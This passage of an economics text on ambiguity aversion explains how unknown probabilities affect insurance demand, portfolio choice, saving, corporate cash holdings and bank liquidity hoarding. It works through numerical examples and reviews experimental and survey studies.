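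The experiment does not test whether ambiguity reduces the value of a small cut in the probability of a loss. Reducing the probability to zero removes both the risk and the ambiguity, so an ambiguity-averse person should pay more for it. In the homeowner example, the most she will pay to rule out a fire rises from 12.9 to 14.9, and she would pay the same to rule out any fire damage.

Di Mauro and Maffioletti classed 27 of the students as averse to ambiguity when a loss was unlikely but attracted to it when a loss was likely. Nine were averse at every probability, two followed maxmin, and seventeen behaved like expected-utility maximisers. These choices are also a problem for a concave φ, which implies aversion at every probability. It may describe people better when they insure against rare losses than when they face likely ones.

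Ozdemir (2007), in *Valuation of Self-Insurance and Self-Protection under Ambiguity*, made the size of the loss ambiguous instead of its probability. Ambiguity again had a weak effect on bids. Participants bid more under ambiguity when the possible losses were small, but not when they were large. Six percent of participants followed maxmin.

Bajtelsmit, Coats and Thistle (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices*, found results closer to what Alary and colleagues predicted. People were more likely to buy insurance as the probability of a loss rose in an ambiguous way. When they could not buy insurance, they invested less in precaution if the probability was ambiguous than if they knew it. Bajtelsmit and colleagues suggest this may help explain why people overinsure against legal liability instead of taking enough care to avoid it.

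Liability rules can also change the effect of ambiguity. In the experiment reported in *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, 2016), participants acted as firms that could invest to make an industrial accident less likely. They invested more under ambiguity than with known probabilities when firms had to pay for all the damage, but less when a firm could lose no more than its assets. Lampach and colleagues had expected more investment in both cases. A bankrupt firm would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so giving more weight to an accident should make safety spending seem cheaper.

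In *Risk and ambiguity in a public good game*, Van Driessche, Boun My and Brunette (2024) had people divide a budget between making a loss less likely and making it smaller. Participants played in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, a climate disaster could cost every member 200 units of experimental money. Each player had 25 tokens to spend. A token spent on mitigation lowered the whole group's chance of a disaster by 0.67 percentage points, while a token spent on adaptation lowered only that player's loss, by 1.3%. The starting probability of a disaster was 83.3% in the version with known odds, and could be 70%, 83.3% or 96.7% in the ambiguous version.

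Ambiguity did not change average spending on mitigation. Mitigation lowered all three probabilities equally, whereas adaptation was worth more when a disaster was more likely, so in theory ambiguity-averse players should have moved tokens to adaptation. But a selfish, risk-neutral player had little room to do so, because even with known odds they would put everything into adaptation unless the group spent at least 49 tokens on mitigation. Players who spent more on mitigation may have been thinking of the group. Individual choices varied with players' attitudes to ambiguity, and in more than half of cases players were willing to pay to learn the starting probability.

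Other studies that Van Driessche and colleagues review also have mixed results. Claudia Keser and Claude Montmarquette found that ambiguity reduced voluntary contributions towards lowering the chance of a shared loss. Francisco Alpizar and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion encouraged coffee farmers in Costa Rica to adopt technologies for adapting to climate change. Another study, which combined survey questions with measured preferences, found that ambiguity aversion did not affect adaptation.

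## When the hedge itself is doubtful

The homeowner's insurance policy always paid after a fire, so she was unsure only about the odds of a fire. Policies, shares and investment projects can themselves have unknown odds of paying off, and ambiguity aversion then tends to make them less attractive.

Suppose a claim pays 100 if the coming season is dry, and the chance of a dry season is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A farmer would lose 100 in a dry season. If she is risk neutral and follows maxmin, she plans for a chance of 0.6 and will pay up to 60 for the claim. An investor with the same preferences but no farm would lose what she paid for the claim in a wet season, so she plans for a chance of 0.4 and will pay no more than 40. The claim removes the farmer's exposure to the unknown probability but creates one for the investor.

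### Prices at which nobody trades

The investor could also sell the claim, promising to pay 100 in a dry season. Her worst case is then a 0.6 chance of a dry season, so she wants at least 60 for it. At any price between 40 and 60, she neither buys nor sells. An expected-utility investor who puts the chance at one half stays out only if the price is exactly 50.

In *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, Dow and Werlang (1988) proved that such a range of prices exists and widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty. Economists call this portfolio inertia. Dow and Werlang used probabilities that need not add up to one (here 0.4 for dry and 0.4 for wet) instead of a set of distributions, but in this example the two approaches give the same result. Risk aversion does not change the limits of 40 and 60, because it hardly matters for a very small purchase.

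The smooth model has no such range. An investor who holds none of the asset has the same expected utility under every candidate distribution, so there is nothing for φ to reweight. She therefore buys a little whenever the average return is favourable, and her pessimism grows only as she buys more. The table shows this for an investor with wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility, who can buy any fraction of a claim priced at 45. She gives equal weight to a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance that the claim pays. The last column shows the sure gain she would value as much as the opportunity to buy.

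| Preferences | Amount spent on the claim | Value of being able to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 9.1 | 0.50 |
| Exponential φ, θ = 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.36 |
| Exponential φ, θ = 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Maxmin | 0 | 0 |

### When more aversion raises demand

Demand decreases down the rows of the table, but it need not do so for other assets. *Portfolio Choices and Asset Prices* (Gollier, 2011), mentioned earlier, gives an example of the opposite result.

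In his example, the investor has wealth of 2. Each extra unit of wealth is worth 1 to her until she reaches 3, and only 0.3 after that. She can invest in an asset whose return per unit follows one of two distributions with the same average:

- In the safer one, to which she gives a weight of 95%, she loses 1 with a chance of 0.2, breaks even with a chance of 0.2, and gains 1 with a chance of 0.6.
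- In the riskier one, she loses 1 with a chance of 0.2, loses 0.25 with a chance of 0.15, gains 0.75 with a chance of 0.35, and gains 1.25 with a chance of 0.3.

If she is neutral towards ambiguity, she invests 1, which brings her wealth to exactly 3 if the asset gains 1. The riskier distribution gives her lower expected utility, so ambiguity aversion makes her put more weight on it. Under that distribution, an investment of 1 often gains only 0.75 and leaves her wealth below 3, where extra wealth is still worth a lot to her, so she invests more. With an exponential φ and θ = 0.02, she invests 1.204. As her aversion grows without limit, her investment approaches 4/3, which would bring her wealth to 3 at a return of 0.75.

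Gollier rules this out with a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio order. For any two candidate distributions, the probability of each return under the better one, divided by its probability under the worse one, must rise with the return. More ambiguity aversion then always lowers demand, whatever the investor's attitude to risk. The condition holds if all the distributions have the same two possible returns, as with the weather claim.

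If relative risk aversion is no greater than 1, a weaker ranking is enough, in which the better distribution only makes high returns more likely. Gollier does not find this condition very convincing, since economists usually assume higher risk aversion. He expects the perverse case to be rare and compares it to a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises.

*Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings* (Xepapadeas and Vardas, 2004) derives a robust portfolio rule under which an investor choosing among several risky assets can also hold more of them in total than one who trusts her model. With two risky assets, she holds more of one and less of the other.

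### Insurance that may not pay

An insurer can go bankrupt, dispute a claim or pay late. A policyholder who has a loss and receives nothing is worse off than if she had not bought the policy, because she has also paid the premium. Peter and Ying (2020), in *Do you trust your insurer*, studied what happens when she does not know how likely the insurer is to fail to pay.

Suppose the homeowner, who could lose 50 of her wealth of 100, now knows that the chance of a fire is 0.2. An insurer charges her 0.20 per unit of cover. The amount she buys depends on how far she can rely on it to pay:

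| Chance that the insurer does not pay | Preferences | Cover bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 50.0 |
| 0.1 | Any | 36.4 |
| 0 or 0.2, with equal weight | Smooth, φ(z) = −exp(−10z) | 34.9 |
| 0 or 0.2 | Maxmin | 23.7 |

In the earlier example, with the same φ, doubt about the chance of a fire raised her cover from 26.7 to 35.0. Doubt about the insurer lowers her cover, but only slightly unless she is very averse to ambiguity.

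Ambiguity aversion makes her act as though non-payment were more likely, so she expects less benefit from cover. She also gives more weight to the case in which the premium hurts most, when she has had a fire and the insurer has not paid. Both effects lower demand, so Peter and Ying can prove that greater ambiguity aversion always reduces cover for a risk-averse buyer. Neil Doherty and Harris Schlesinger showed in 1990 that greater risk aversion has no such clear effect. This is because more cover brings her wealth after a paid claim closer to her wealth without a loss, but widens the gap between a paid claim and an unpaid one.

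Widening the range of possible non-payment rates can lead her to buy more or less cover. A wider range makes insurance a less effective hedge, which is a reason to buy less. It also makes her expected utility more uncertain, which is a reason to buy more, because extra cover would raise her expected utility if the insurer turns out to be reliable. Peter and Ying show that the first effect is stronger, so cover falls, if relative prudence in ambiguity preferences is between 0 and 2. Peter found the same upper limit for saving.

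In *Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*, Biener, Landmann and Santana tested the effect of unknown odds directly in the Philippines. Participants started with 210 and had a 30% chance of losing 150, and insurance against this loss cost 50. An insured participant whose claim failed would keep 10, while an uninsured one with the same loss would keep 60. A known 10% chance of non-payment reduced the share who bought insurance by 17.1 percentage points. When participants did not know the chance, the share fell by a further 14.5 points. The effect of not knowing hardly faded with experience, partly because participants ignored what happened to others.

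Biener and colleagues note that pessimistic beliefs would explain their results as well as ambiguity aversion does. The same problem affects *The demand for insurance under limited trust* (Dercon, Gunning and Zeitlin, 2015), a study of Kenyan tea farmers' decisions about health insurance sold at close to a fair price. The farmers bought as though they thought a valid claim had only a 24% to 47% chance of being paid. More risk-averse farmers were less likely to buy, which makes sense if they feared paying the premium and then bearing the loss anyway.

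### Rainfall insurance in Africa

Doubt about payment is especially common with index insurance, which pays according to a measurement such as rainfall at a nearby weather station. The insurer does not have to inspect each farm, but a farmer whose crop fails receives nothing if enough rain fell at the station. The risk of this mismatch is called basis risk, and farmers rarely know how large it is.

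Bryan (2018), in *Ambiguity aversion decreases the impact of partial insurance*, argues that ambiguity-averse farmers have trouble judging whether such a contract reduces their risk. The problem is worst with a new crop or technique. A farmer who does not know how a new seed responds to drought cannot tell whether rainfall insurance will pay when the crop fails. Data from two randomised trials, in Malawi and Kenya, fit this theory. But the trials did not vary ambiguity, so the test depends on comparing ambiguity-averse farmers with other farmers, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

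Ghada Elabed and Michael Carter also found in 2015 that ambiguity aversion lowers demand for index insurance, and Serfilippi, Carter and Guirkinger describe the reduction as radical.

The newest of these studies is harder to interpret. In *Ambiguity aversion and the adoption of weather index-based insurance*, Lwiza and Barkley (2025) offered 291 Ugandan coffee farmers a small insurance contract in each of three rounds, with real payments. They classed the 58% of farmers who preferred drawing from a container with known odds as ambiguity averse. In their main regression, these farmers were 6.3 percentage points less likely to buy the insurance.

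The raw figures show the opposite. Ambiguity-averse farmers bought more often in every round:

| Share buying insurance | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity averse | 92% | 78% | 75% |
| Ambiguity seeking | 76% | 63% | 48% |

Location explains much of the reversal. In the Central region, 73% of farmers were ambiguity averse and 95% bought insurance; in the Western region, the figures were 34% and 38%. Lwiza and Barkley find a negative effect within each region after adjusting for farmers' other characteristics and earlier purchases. That may be the better comparison, but because the result changes sign with the controls, it is weak evidence that ambiguity aversion discourages buying.

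In an experiment in Tanzania, Dougherty, Flatnes and colleagues (2020) found that ambiguity raised demand for insurance (*Climate change and index insurance demand*). As they describe in an earlier version, 471 farmers imagined growing sunflowers worth 200,000 shillings in a good season and nothing in a drought. In some rounds they knew that two of the ten balls in a bag stood for drought. In others the number could be one, two or three. The farmers would pay about 42,000 shillings for insurance when they knew the odds, and 12% more when they did not.

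The difference is that this insurance had no basis risk. It repaid the whole crop after every drought, so buying it removed all the ambiguity. The farmers were in the same position as the homeowner with a reliable policy. They were also far less cautious than maxmin predicts. At the level of risk aversion that Dougherty and colleagues estimate, a maxmin farmer would plan for three drought balls and pay 48% more.

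With real index insurance, both the weather and the payout are ambiguous, so ambiguity aversion could raise or lower demand. Cecchi, Lensink and Slingerland (2024), in *Ambiguity attitudes and demand for weather index insurance with and without a credit bundle*, found both effects among 276 women farmers in Kenya. Women who were more averse to ambiguity were willing to pay more for ordinary index insurance, despite its basis risk. But they were willing to pay less for a version that collected the premium after the harvest and deducted it from any payout in a bad year, perhaps because the terms seemed less clear.

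An earlier trial had given some of these women free insurance at random. Cecchi and colleagues used this to show that ambiguity aversion discourages people from buying insurance that is new to them, but encourages it once they understand the product. This might explain why studies of newly introduced insurance tend to find that ambiguity aversion reduces demand.

### Owning no shares

Many households own no shares, although shares have earned much more than safe assets on average. Under expected utility, everyone should own at least a few shares if their average return is above the safe rate and buying them costs nothing. Portfolio inertia is one explanation, since a maxmin household stays out if the worst average return it considers possible is below the safe rate.

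Gollier offers another, based on the smooth model. When the candidate returns are normal and differ only in their average, and preferences have a convenient form, the amount invested is

α = μ / (A[σ² + (1 + γ)σ₀²]).

Here μ is the average extra return on shares, A is risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the return, σ₀² is the variance of the investor's beliefs about its average, and γ is her ambiguity aversion. If σ is 20% and γ is 10, ambiguity aversion reduces her holding by 9% when σ₀ is 2% and by 37% when σ₀ is 5%. It never reduces the holding to zero, but it makes investing less valuable, so a fixed cost of opening an account or learning about shares is more likely to keep her from investing. In the weather example, a cost of 0.40 would deter the investor with θ = 0.1, who values the opportunity at 0.36, but not the expected-utility investor, who values it at 0.50.

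Survey evidence generally agrees with the theory. Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg, Olivia Mitchell and Kim Peijnenburg (2016) asked a representative sample of Americans Ellsberg-style questions. More ambiguity-averse people were less likely to own shares and owned fewer foreign shares, but were more likely to own shares in their employer. This last result makes sense if people consider their employer's prospects less ambiguous than those of other companies. General caution would not explain it, because owning the employer's shares puts a worker's job and savings at risk together.

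Choices about urns may be a poor guide to how people feel about real investments, so Kanin Anantanasuwong and colleagues (2024) asked Dutch investors about a familiar company's shares, two stock indices and Bitcoin. Investors who were averse to ambiguity about one of these were usually averse to it about the others, but the ambiguity they perceived varied more between investments. Both aversion and perceived ambiguity were correlated with what people owned, but we cannot infer from this how many people would buy shares if returns became less ambiguous.

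### Investments that cannot be undone

A company usually cannot recover all the money it spends on a factory, so it may prefer to wait for more information before investing. Whether ambiguity makes the company wait longer depends on whether investing exposes it to the ambiguity or resolves the ambiguity.

Suppose a factory costs 100, earns 20 in its first year, and is then worth 160 if demand is strong or 60 if demand is weak. If the company waits a year, it gives up the 20 but sees demand before deciding, so it builds only if demand is strong, for a gain of 60. There is no interest, and the chance of strong demand, p, is between 0.4 and 0.8. At p = 0.6, the middle of the range, building now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 36, so a risk-neutral company builds. A maxmin company plans for p = 0.4, where building now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 24, so it waits, and its cash reserve is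 100 larger as a side effect of the delay.

Now suppose the company can instead sell the project today for a sure profit of 30. If it is neutral towards ambiguity, it refuses because waiting is worth 36, but under maxmin it accepts because waiting is worth only 24. Ambiguity makes it act sooner, since selling ends its exposure to demand. Jianjun Miao and Neng Wang (2011) make this distinction in a general model. Ambiguity that ends when the decision-maker acts speeds up the decision, while ambiguity about the payoff from acting can delay it.

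In both cases, ambiguity lowers the value of the opportunity. Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki (2007) emphasised that ordinary risk raises it. If the factory were worth 180 or 30 instead of 160 or 60, its average value at p = 0.6 would still be 120, but waiting would be worth 48 instead of 36, because the company would gain more in good times and could still avoid building in bad ones.

### Saving at an unknown return

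Savings are also a doubtful hedge if their return is ambiguous. Suppose a consumer has 100 this year and no income next year, and each unit she saves will become either 0.8 or 1.2 units, but she does not know which. A maxmin saver plans for 0.8. This gives her a reason to save less, because each unit saved buys less consumption next year (the substitution effect), and a reason to save more, because she expects to be poorer next year (the income effect).

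Relative risk aversion determines which effect is larger, because it measures how quickly the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as she consumes more. The table compares a maxmin saver with an expected-utility saver who weights the two returns equally.

| Relative risk aversion | Saving, expected utility | Saving, maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.7 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 52.8 |
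| 4 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

The effects cancel when relative risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility). Above 1, she saves more because she fears a low return. Gollier's condition that relative risk aversion be at most 1 comes from the same trade-off.

Most people expect some income next year, which weakens the income effect because a low return makes a smaller difference to what they can spend. A unit saved at return R is worth R u′(y + Rs) next year, where y is income and s is saving. A lower R raises this value only if relative risk aversion times the share of next year's consumption that comes from savings exceeds 1. With a relative risk aversion of 2, this requires savings to pay for more than half of that consumption. If the consumer in the table will earn 50 next year, her savings pay for much less than half, and maxmin lowers her saving from 24.7 to 23.3. Fear of low returns is therefore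 more likely to raise saving among retired people living on their savings than among workers.

Portfolio inertia can also apply to saving. Suppose a consumer with logarithmic utility earns 100 in both years, and can save or borrow at a return between 0.9 and 1.3. If she gave the two extremes equal weight, she would save about 4.5. Under maxmin she neither saves nor borrows, because she plans for 0.9 when she considers saving and for 1.3 when she considers borrowing.

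The saver in these examples has no safe asset. If a maxmin saver has a safe account that pays more than her worst-case return on other assets, she keeps all her savings in the account. Ambiguity about the other assets then increases her safe reserve, even if she saves no more in total.

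## What household and company data show

The most direct way to test whether ambiguity raises saving is to give two groups the same uncertain income, tell only one of them the odds, and compare what they save. Few researchers have done this. Most evidence on households comes from surveys that measure related things, such as attitudes to bets on draws from urns. There is more evidence on companies' cash holdings, but the results seem to conflict.

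### Saving experiments

Enrica Carbone and Gerardo Infante ran two experiments of this kind, the later one with Konstantinos Georgalos. In each period, participants received 5 or 15 tokens, depending on the colour of a ball drawn from a container with equal numbers of two colours. They converted some tokens into money and saved the rest at interest. They could not borrow, and any savings left after the last period were worthless. Each extra token converted in a period earned less than the one before, which gave participants the same reasons to save as a consumer with convex marginal utility. Only some participants knew that the two colours were equally common.

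In *The Effect of a Short Planning Horizon on Intertemporal Consumption Choices*, Carbone and Infante (2014) had 30 students play five "lives" of five periods each. Students who did not know the odds consumed less, on average, than was optimal given their wealth, especially in the first three lives. Students who knew the odds consumed too much early in each life. In the last two lives, the first group also began to consume too much early on. By the end they had seen 25 balls, so they probably had a good idea of the odds. The effect looks strong, but each condition had only one session, with about ten students.

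Carbone, Georgalos and Infante (2019), in *Individual vs. Group Decision Making*, had 170 participants play two lives of 15 periods each, either alone or in pairs. Subtracting average consumption from average wealth gives the average number of tokens they saved:

| | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| Pairs | 14.3 | 13.2 |

Individuals saved 17% more when they did not know the odds, but pairs saved 7% less. Both differences are small compared with the variation in wealth within each condition. Participants typically consumed too much in nine or ten of the 15 periods and acted as though they were looking only four or five periods ahead.

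Neither experiment measured attitudes to ambiguity, so something other than ambiguity aversion may explain the extra saving. Carbone and Infante point out that their students may have started with pessimistic beliefs and revised them as they saw more balls.

Another explanation requires neither pessimism nor ambiguity aversion. A participant who considers every possible mix of the two colours equally likely gives herself an even chance of a high income next period, just as she would if she knew the odds. But several low draws would suggest that most of the balls are the bad colour and her income will stay low. The variance of her total income over 15 periods is therefore 5.7 times as large as with known odds. An ordinary prudent saver would build a larger buffer for that reason alone.

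### Testing for ambiguity prudence

In the two-period theory, the effect of ambiguity on saving depends partly on the third derivative of φ. Baillon, Schlesinger and van de Kuilen (2017), in *Measuring higher order ambiguity preferences*, tested its sign with 199 students in Rotterdam, using bets on decks of cards. In a typical task, all the cards were red or all were black, and the students did not know which. They chose between two ways of winning €30:

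- With one colour, the chance of winning is 25%. With the other, it is somewhere between 25% and 75%.
- With one colour, the chance of winning is 50%. With the other, it is somewhere between 0% and 50%.

The average chance is 37.5% in both bets. Someone who prefers the first would rather face the ambiguity when her chances are otherwise good. In the smooth model, this preference means that φ‴ is positive. Baillon (2017) calls this condition ambiguity prudence in *Prudence with Respect to Ambiguity*, while Berger uses the same term for a stronger condition.

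The students chose the ambiguity-prudent bet in an average of 3.10 out of five tasks and the ambiguity-averse bet in 2.95. Both averages are above the 2.5 expected from random choice, and the differences are statistically significant. Ordinary prudence (3.54) and risk aversion (4.20) were more common. Ambiguity aversion was low mainly because of one task, in which 142 students preferred an unknown chance between zero and two thirds to a known chance of one third.

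Students could switch the winning colours if they suspected the experimenters of stacking a deck, and they did so in 21% of choices. Ordinary prudence and ambiguity prudence were uncorrelated, so how someone responds to known risks does not predict how they will respond to ambiguity.

These results do not show that ambiguity makes people save more. The tasks measured how common ambiguity prudence is, but not how strong it is, which also affects saving. The quadratic consumer with φ(z) = −(10 − z)³ would have chosen the prudent bet every time, yet she borrowed when her income became ambiguous. Baillon and Placido's finding that most people have constant or decreasing ambiguity aversion is more relevant to saving.

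### Household surveys

*Ambiguity Attitudes and Economic Behavior* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2013) gives more detail on the American survey that linked ambiguity aversion to owning fewer shares. More than 3,000 people chose between a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls and a box with an unknown mix. Drawing a purple ball could win $15. If someone preferred the known box, the researchers lowered its number of purple balls until that person was indifferent between the two. Someone who became indifferent at 40 purple balls had an ambiguity aversion of ten percentage points. Attitude to risk does not affect this measure, because the prize is the same for both boxes.

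About half the respondents were averse to ambiguity, 12% were neutral and 37% were attracted to it. More averse respondents were more likely to have planned for retirement. This is the survey's closest link to saving, but people who plan for retirement don't necessarily save more for it.

Most people liked ambiguity when they were unlikely to win and disliked it when they were likely to win. Dimmock and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to treat all unknown chances as closer to even than they are. People with a stronger tendency were more likely to have insurance. The tendency might also lead people to save more against an unlikely event, such as losing a secure job, because they would exaggerate its probability.

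In the question with two colours, only a purple ball could win, so someone who thought the unknown box contained few purple balls would look averse to ambiguity. Asking about orange as well would distinguish this belief from ambiguity aversion, because she would then prefer the unknown box. Other researchers have estimated beliefs separately, as Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018) did for each subject in *The Strength of Sensitivity to Ambiguity*. *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments*, the survey of Dutch investors mentioned earlier, also separates how much ambiguity people perceive from how much they dislike it. Either could make a household save more. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring ambiguity attitude*, derive a measure for Americans and the Dutch from multiplier preferences.

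Surveys that ask about saving usually measure uncertainty more loosely. The European Central Bank (ECB) asks euro-area households how well they can predict their financial situation. Dimou, Dossche and colleagues (2026) find that more uncertain households spend less and save more. Dimou, Flaccadoro and Gareis (2026), in *The household saving rate revisited*, suggest that uncertainty about policy and people's own circumstances may have helped keep saving well above its pre-pandemic average.

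But someone who knows she has an even chance of losing her job will also find her finances hard to predict, so these answers reflect both risk and ambiguity. They also depend on how much money people already have. According to the ECB (2026), 53% of households short of liquid funds find their finances hard to predict, compared with 24% of other households. Many of the households with the most reason to build a reserve are therefore the least able to do so. Causation may also run the other way, since one unexpected bill can upset the plans of a household without savings.

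American data cast doubt on even the ordinary precautionary motive. *The surprisingly low importance of income uncertainty for precaution* uses the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which households report how much they want to hold for emergencies. Households that are less certain of their income neither want larger reserves nor hold more liquid savings, and few mention unemployment as a reason to save.

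A larger test is under way in Germany. *Households' economic response to their perceived income uncertainty* (Chen, 2025) sets out a plan to survey roughly 3,000 members of the Bundesbank's household panel on how they would divide their income between spending, saving and repaying debt. Everyone first answers for a guaranteed income. Half then consider an income that could be 20% or 40% higher or lower with equal odds, and the other half consider the same changes without knowing the odds. Panel members also report how likely they think various changes in their own income are. Comparing those answers with their choices could help separate ambiguity aversion from pessimism. Chen registered the design in November 2025, before collecting the data, and predicted that people would save at least as much under ambiguity as under known risk.

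### Companies that hold more cash

Companies publish their cash holdings, so the main difficulty is measuring the ambiguity they face. *The Impact of Ambiguity on Managerial Investment and Cash Holdings* (Neamtiu, White and colleagues, 2014) uses two economy-wide measures. The first is the variance premium, which is the stock-market variance implied by option prices minus the variance investors can reasonably expect. Investors who distrust their forecasts may pay extra for options that protect against a crash, which would raise this premium. The second is how much professional forecasters disagree about future corporate profits.

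When ambiguity is high by these measures, companies invest less and hold more cash. Neamtiu and colleagues' explanation is that managers judge projects by the worst probabilities they consider plausible, and so keep the money in safe assets instead. The results remain after adjusting for risk, investor sentiment and economic conditions. Ambiguity also lowers the value of investment opportunities, while risk raises it, as Nishimura and Ozaki's theory predicts. These opposite effects are good evidence that the measures capture something other than ordinary risk.

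These measures of ambiguity are still imperfect. The variance premium can rise because investors have become more risk averse. Forecasters may disagree because they have different information, even if each of them is confident, or they may all agree on a forecast that none of them trusts. Every company also faces the same economy-wide ambiguity in a given period, so a sample of thousands of companies provides only as many separate readings of it as there are periods. If credit is scarce in the most ambiguous periods, companies have another reason to hold cash.

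Another study avoids part of this problem by measuring each company's ambiguity separately, using the text of US annual reports from 1995 to 2013. Measured ambiguity is high in high-tech industries, while measured risk is high for companies that sell standardised goods. Companies tend to hold more cash when their ambiguity rises and are more likely to use derivatives when their risk rises. This makes sense because a company can buy a derivative on the price of copper but not on whether its new technology will work.

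Comparing each company with itself over time rules out permanent differences between companies as an explanation, but not changes that affect both the wording of a company's reports and its cash holdings. For example, a company that moves into research may describe its prospects more vaguely and also need more cash, because lenders are reluctant to finance research. Managers who become more cautious may also write more cautious reports and hold more cash.

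Dicks and Kim (2021) infer uncertainty from the extra return that shares earn around earnings announcements. In their model, investors demand this return only if they are averse to uncertainty. When the extra return is higher, companies invest less and save more cash. It is also larger for companies that are small, complex or exposed to more political risk, which seems plausible for a measure of ambiguity. Time-additive expected utility cannot explain these patterns, but other preferences without ambiguity aversion might.

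### Why ambiguity aversion can also reduce cash

Breuer, Rieger and Soypak (2017) find in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Ambiguity Aversion* that investors who are more averse to ambiguity value a company's cash less, and that managers respond by holding less of it. This seems to be the opposite of what the studies above find, but those studies compare periods or companies with different amounts of ambiguity, whereas this one compares investors with different attitudes to it.

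That difference does not resolve the conflict, because more ambiguity and more aversion to it usually shift a decision in the same direction. The company's alternative use for the cash may matter more. Suppose a company has 100 in cash and could spend it on a project that returns 150 if demand is strong and 70 if it is weak. The probability of strong demand is between 0.3 and 0.7. The project is worth 110 at the midpoint, but only 94 under maxmin.

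If the project is available now, an ambiguity-neutral manager invests, while a maxmin manager leaves the money in the bank. As with the factory, the company holds 100 more in cash only because the manager did not invest. This explanation fits the fall in investment that Neamtiu et al. and Dicks and Kim observe.

Now suppose the project is not available until next year, the company cannot borrow for it, and keeping the cash until then costs 2 in tax. Ambiguity-neutral shareholders value the retained cash at 108, so they want the company to keep it. Maxmin shareholders expect the project to lose money. Even if the company abandons it, they get back only 98, so they prefer a dividend of 100 today. In this case, ambiguity aversion lowers the company's cash by 100.

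This second case is close to the theory of Breuer and colleagues, in which companies hold cash so that they can still invest later if they lack outside finance. Shareholders who dislike the ambiguity of those future investments see less value in saving for them. They might feel differently about cash that protects the company from bankruptcy, which would be more like the homeowner's insurance.

The finding could have other causes. As Dimmock and colleagues note, Rieger and Mei Wang found large differences in ambiguity aversion across 45 countries, with Americans the least averse. Countries also differ in their taxes, banks and legal protection for shareholders, all of which affect how much cash companies hold and how much investors think it is worth.

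Models of corporate cash differ on whether ambiguity makes companies hold more or less of it. In *Cash holdings and financing decisions under ambiguity*, by Agliardi, Agliardi and Spanjers, companies keep cash longer if the combined effect of ambiguity and investors' aversion to it is large enough, but investors prefer dividends if it is small. Lee and Rivera (2019) model a manager who is neutral towards risk but averse to ambiguity. More uncertainty about long-term cash flows makes this manager start paying dividends at a lower level of cash, so the company holds a smaller reserve. In models with risk alone, more volatile cash flows lead to a larger reserve. The effect on cash in these models depends on whether managers are unsure about new projects, next year's bills or the company's long-term future, and an economy-wide measure of ambiguity cannot distinguish between these.

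## Why banks hoard liquidity in a crisis

Banks hold cash for needs they cannot predict. In normal times they can keep fairly little, because a bank that runs short can borrow from one with cash to spare. In a crisis, many banks may need cash at once, so a bank that doubts any will be left when it needs to borrow has a reason to stop lending and keep what it has.

Caballero and Krishnamurthy (2008), in *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode*, explain liquidity hoarding with maxmin preferences. In their model, agents know how likely a severe crisis is, but they hoard because they do not know whether they will need cash early or late in it.

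### A place in the queue

The model has many traders, who can represent banks, hedge funds or the trading desks of one investment bank. Each starts with the same amount of cash. A crisis may bring a first wave of urgent cash needs, which affects a random half of the traders. A second wave may follow and affect the other half.

Suppose each trader has 1 unit of cash, the chance of at least one wave is 50%, and the chance of two waves is 20%. A trader with c units of cash in an emergency gets utility of ln c from it. Each unit of cash left when the crisis ends is worth 0.5.

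Before the crisis, the traders agree to insure one another. If all are equally likely to need cash early, the best agreement gives 1.225 to each trader in the first wave and leaves 0.775 for each of the others. The first wave gets more because it is more likely than the second, which has a 40% chance of following once the first arrives.

Suppose a trader knows that she has a 35% chance of needing cash, but not how that chance divides between early and late. The average is 25% early and 10% late, but her own chance of being late could be somewhat higher or lower. Under the agreement, late traders get less. A maxmin trader therefore plans for the highest chance of being late that she considers possible, and wants more cash kept back for the second wave.

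| Highest chance of being late that traders consider possible | Cash for each first-wave trader | Cash for each second-wave trader |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no ambiguity) | 1.225 | 0.775 |
| 12% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 13.75% or more | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the traders no longer insure one another, and each keeps her own cash. What she gets then doesn't depend on her place in the queue, so more ambiguity has no effect. Here, less than four percentage points of ambiguity is enough to end mutual insurance. The harm is modest, about the same as if every trader lost a little over 1% of her cash.

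Caballero and Krishnamurthy apply the model to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A bank far from New York might expect a large outflow at 4 p.m. and fear that other banks would need cash before then. It would keep its Treasury bills and refuse to lend to those banks.

The effect disappears if traders have enough cash, which in the example means at least 2 units each. Each trader can then meet her own need in full whenever it comes, and an extra unit in an emergency is worth no more than one left over at the end. If each has 1.5 units, the agreement without ambiguity pays 1.67 early and 1.33 late, so there is less insurance for ambiguity to undo. Hoarding in this model therefore requires both ambiguity and a shortage of cash.

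### Worst cases that cannot all be true

All the traders know that the chance of a second wave is 20%. If each of them really had a 13.75% chance of needing cash in that wave, the chance of the wave would be 27.5%, because half the traders are in it. Each trader's fear is reasonable on its own, since she may be one of those who are likely to be late. But they cannot all be more likely than average to be late, so together they hold back cash as if a second wave were more likely than they know it to be.

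A central bank can improve on this even if it knows no more than the traders do. It cares about how traders fare on average, which doesn't depend on their unknown places in the queue, so it would move cash back towards the first wave. Any trader would do the same if she had to choose for the whole group.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how we judge welfare. By the traders' own worst-case standard, the outcome is already the best possible. Caballero and Krishnamurthy instead count the utility that traders actually get from their cash, and point out that someone who lived through many such crises would do better on average with more insurance for the first wave. Their standard seems sensible when no trader knows which wave will hit her. If some traders knew that they were likely to be hit late, the change would make them worse off.

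### Why the last resort must come last

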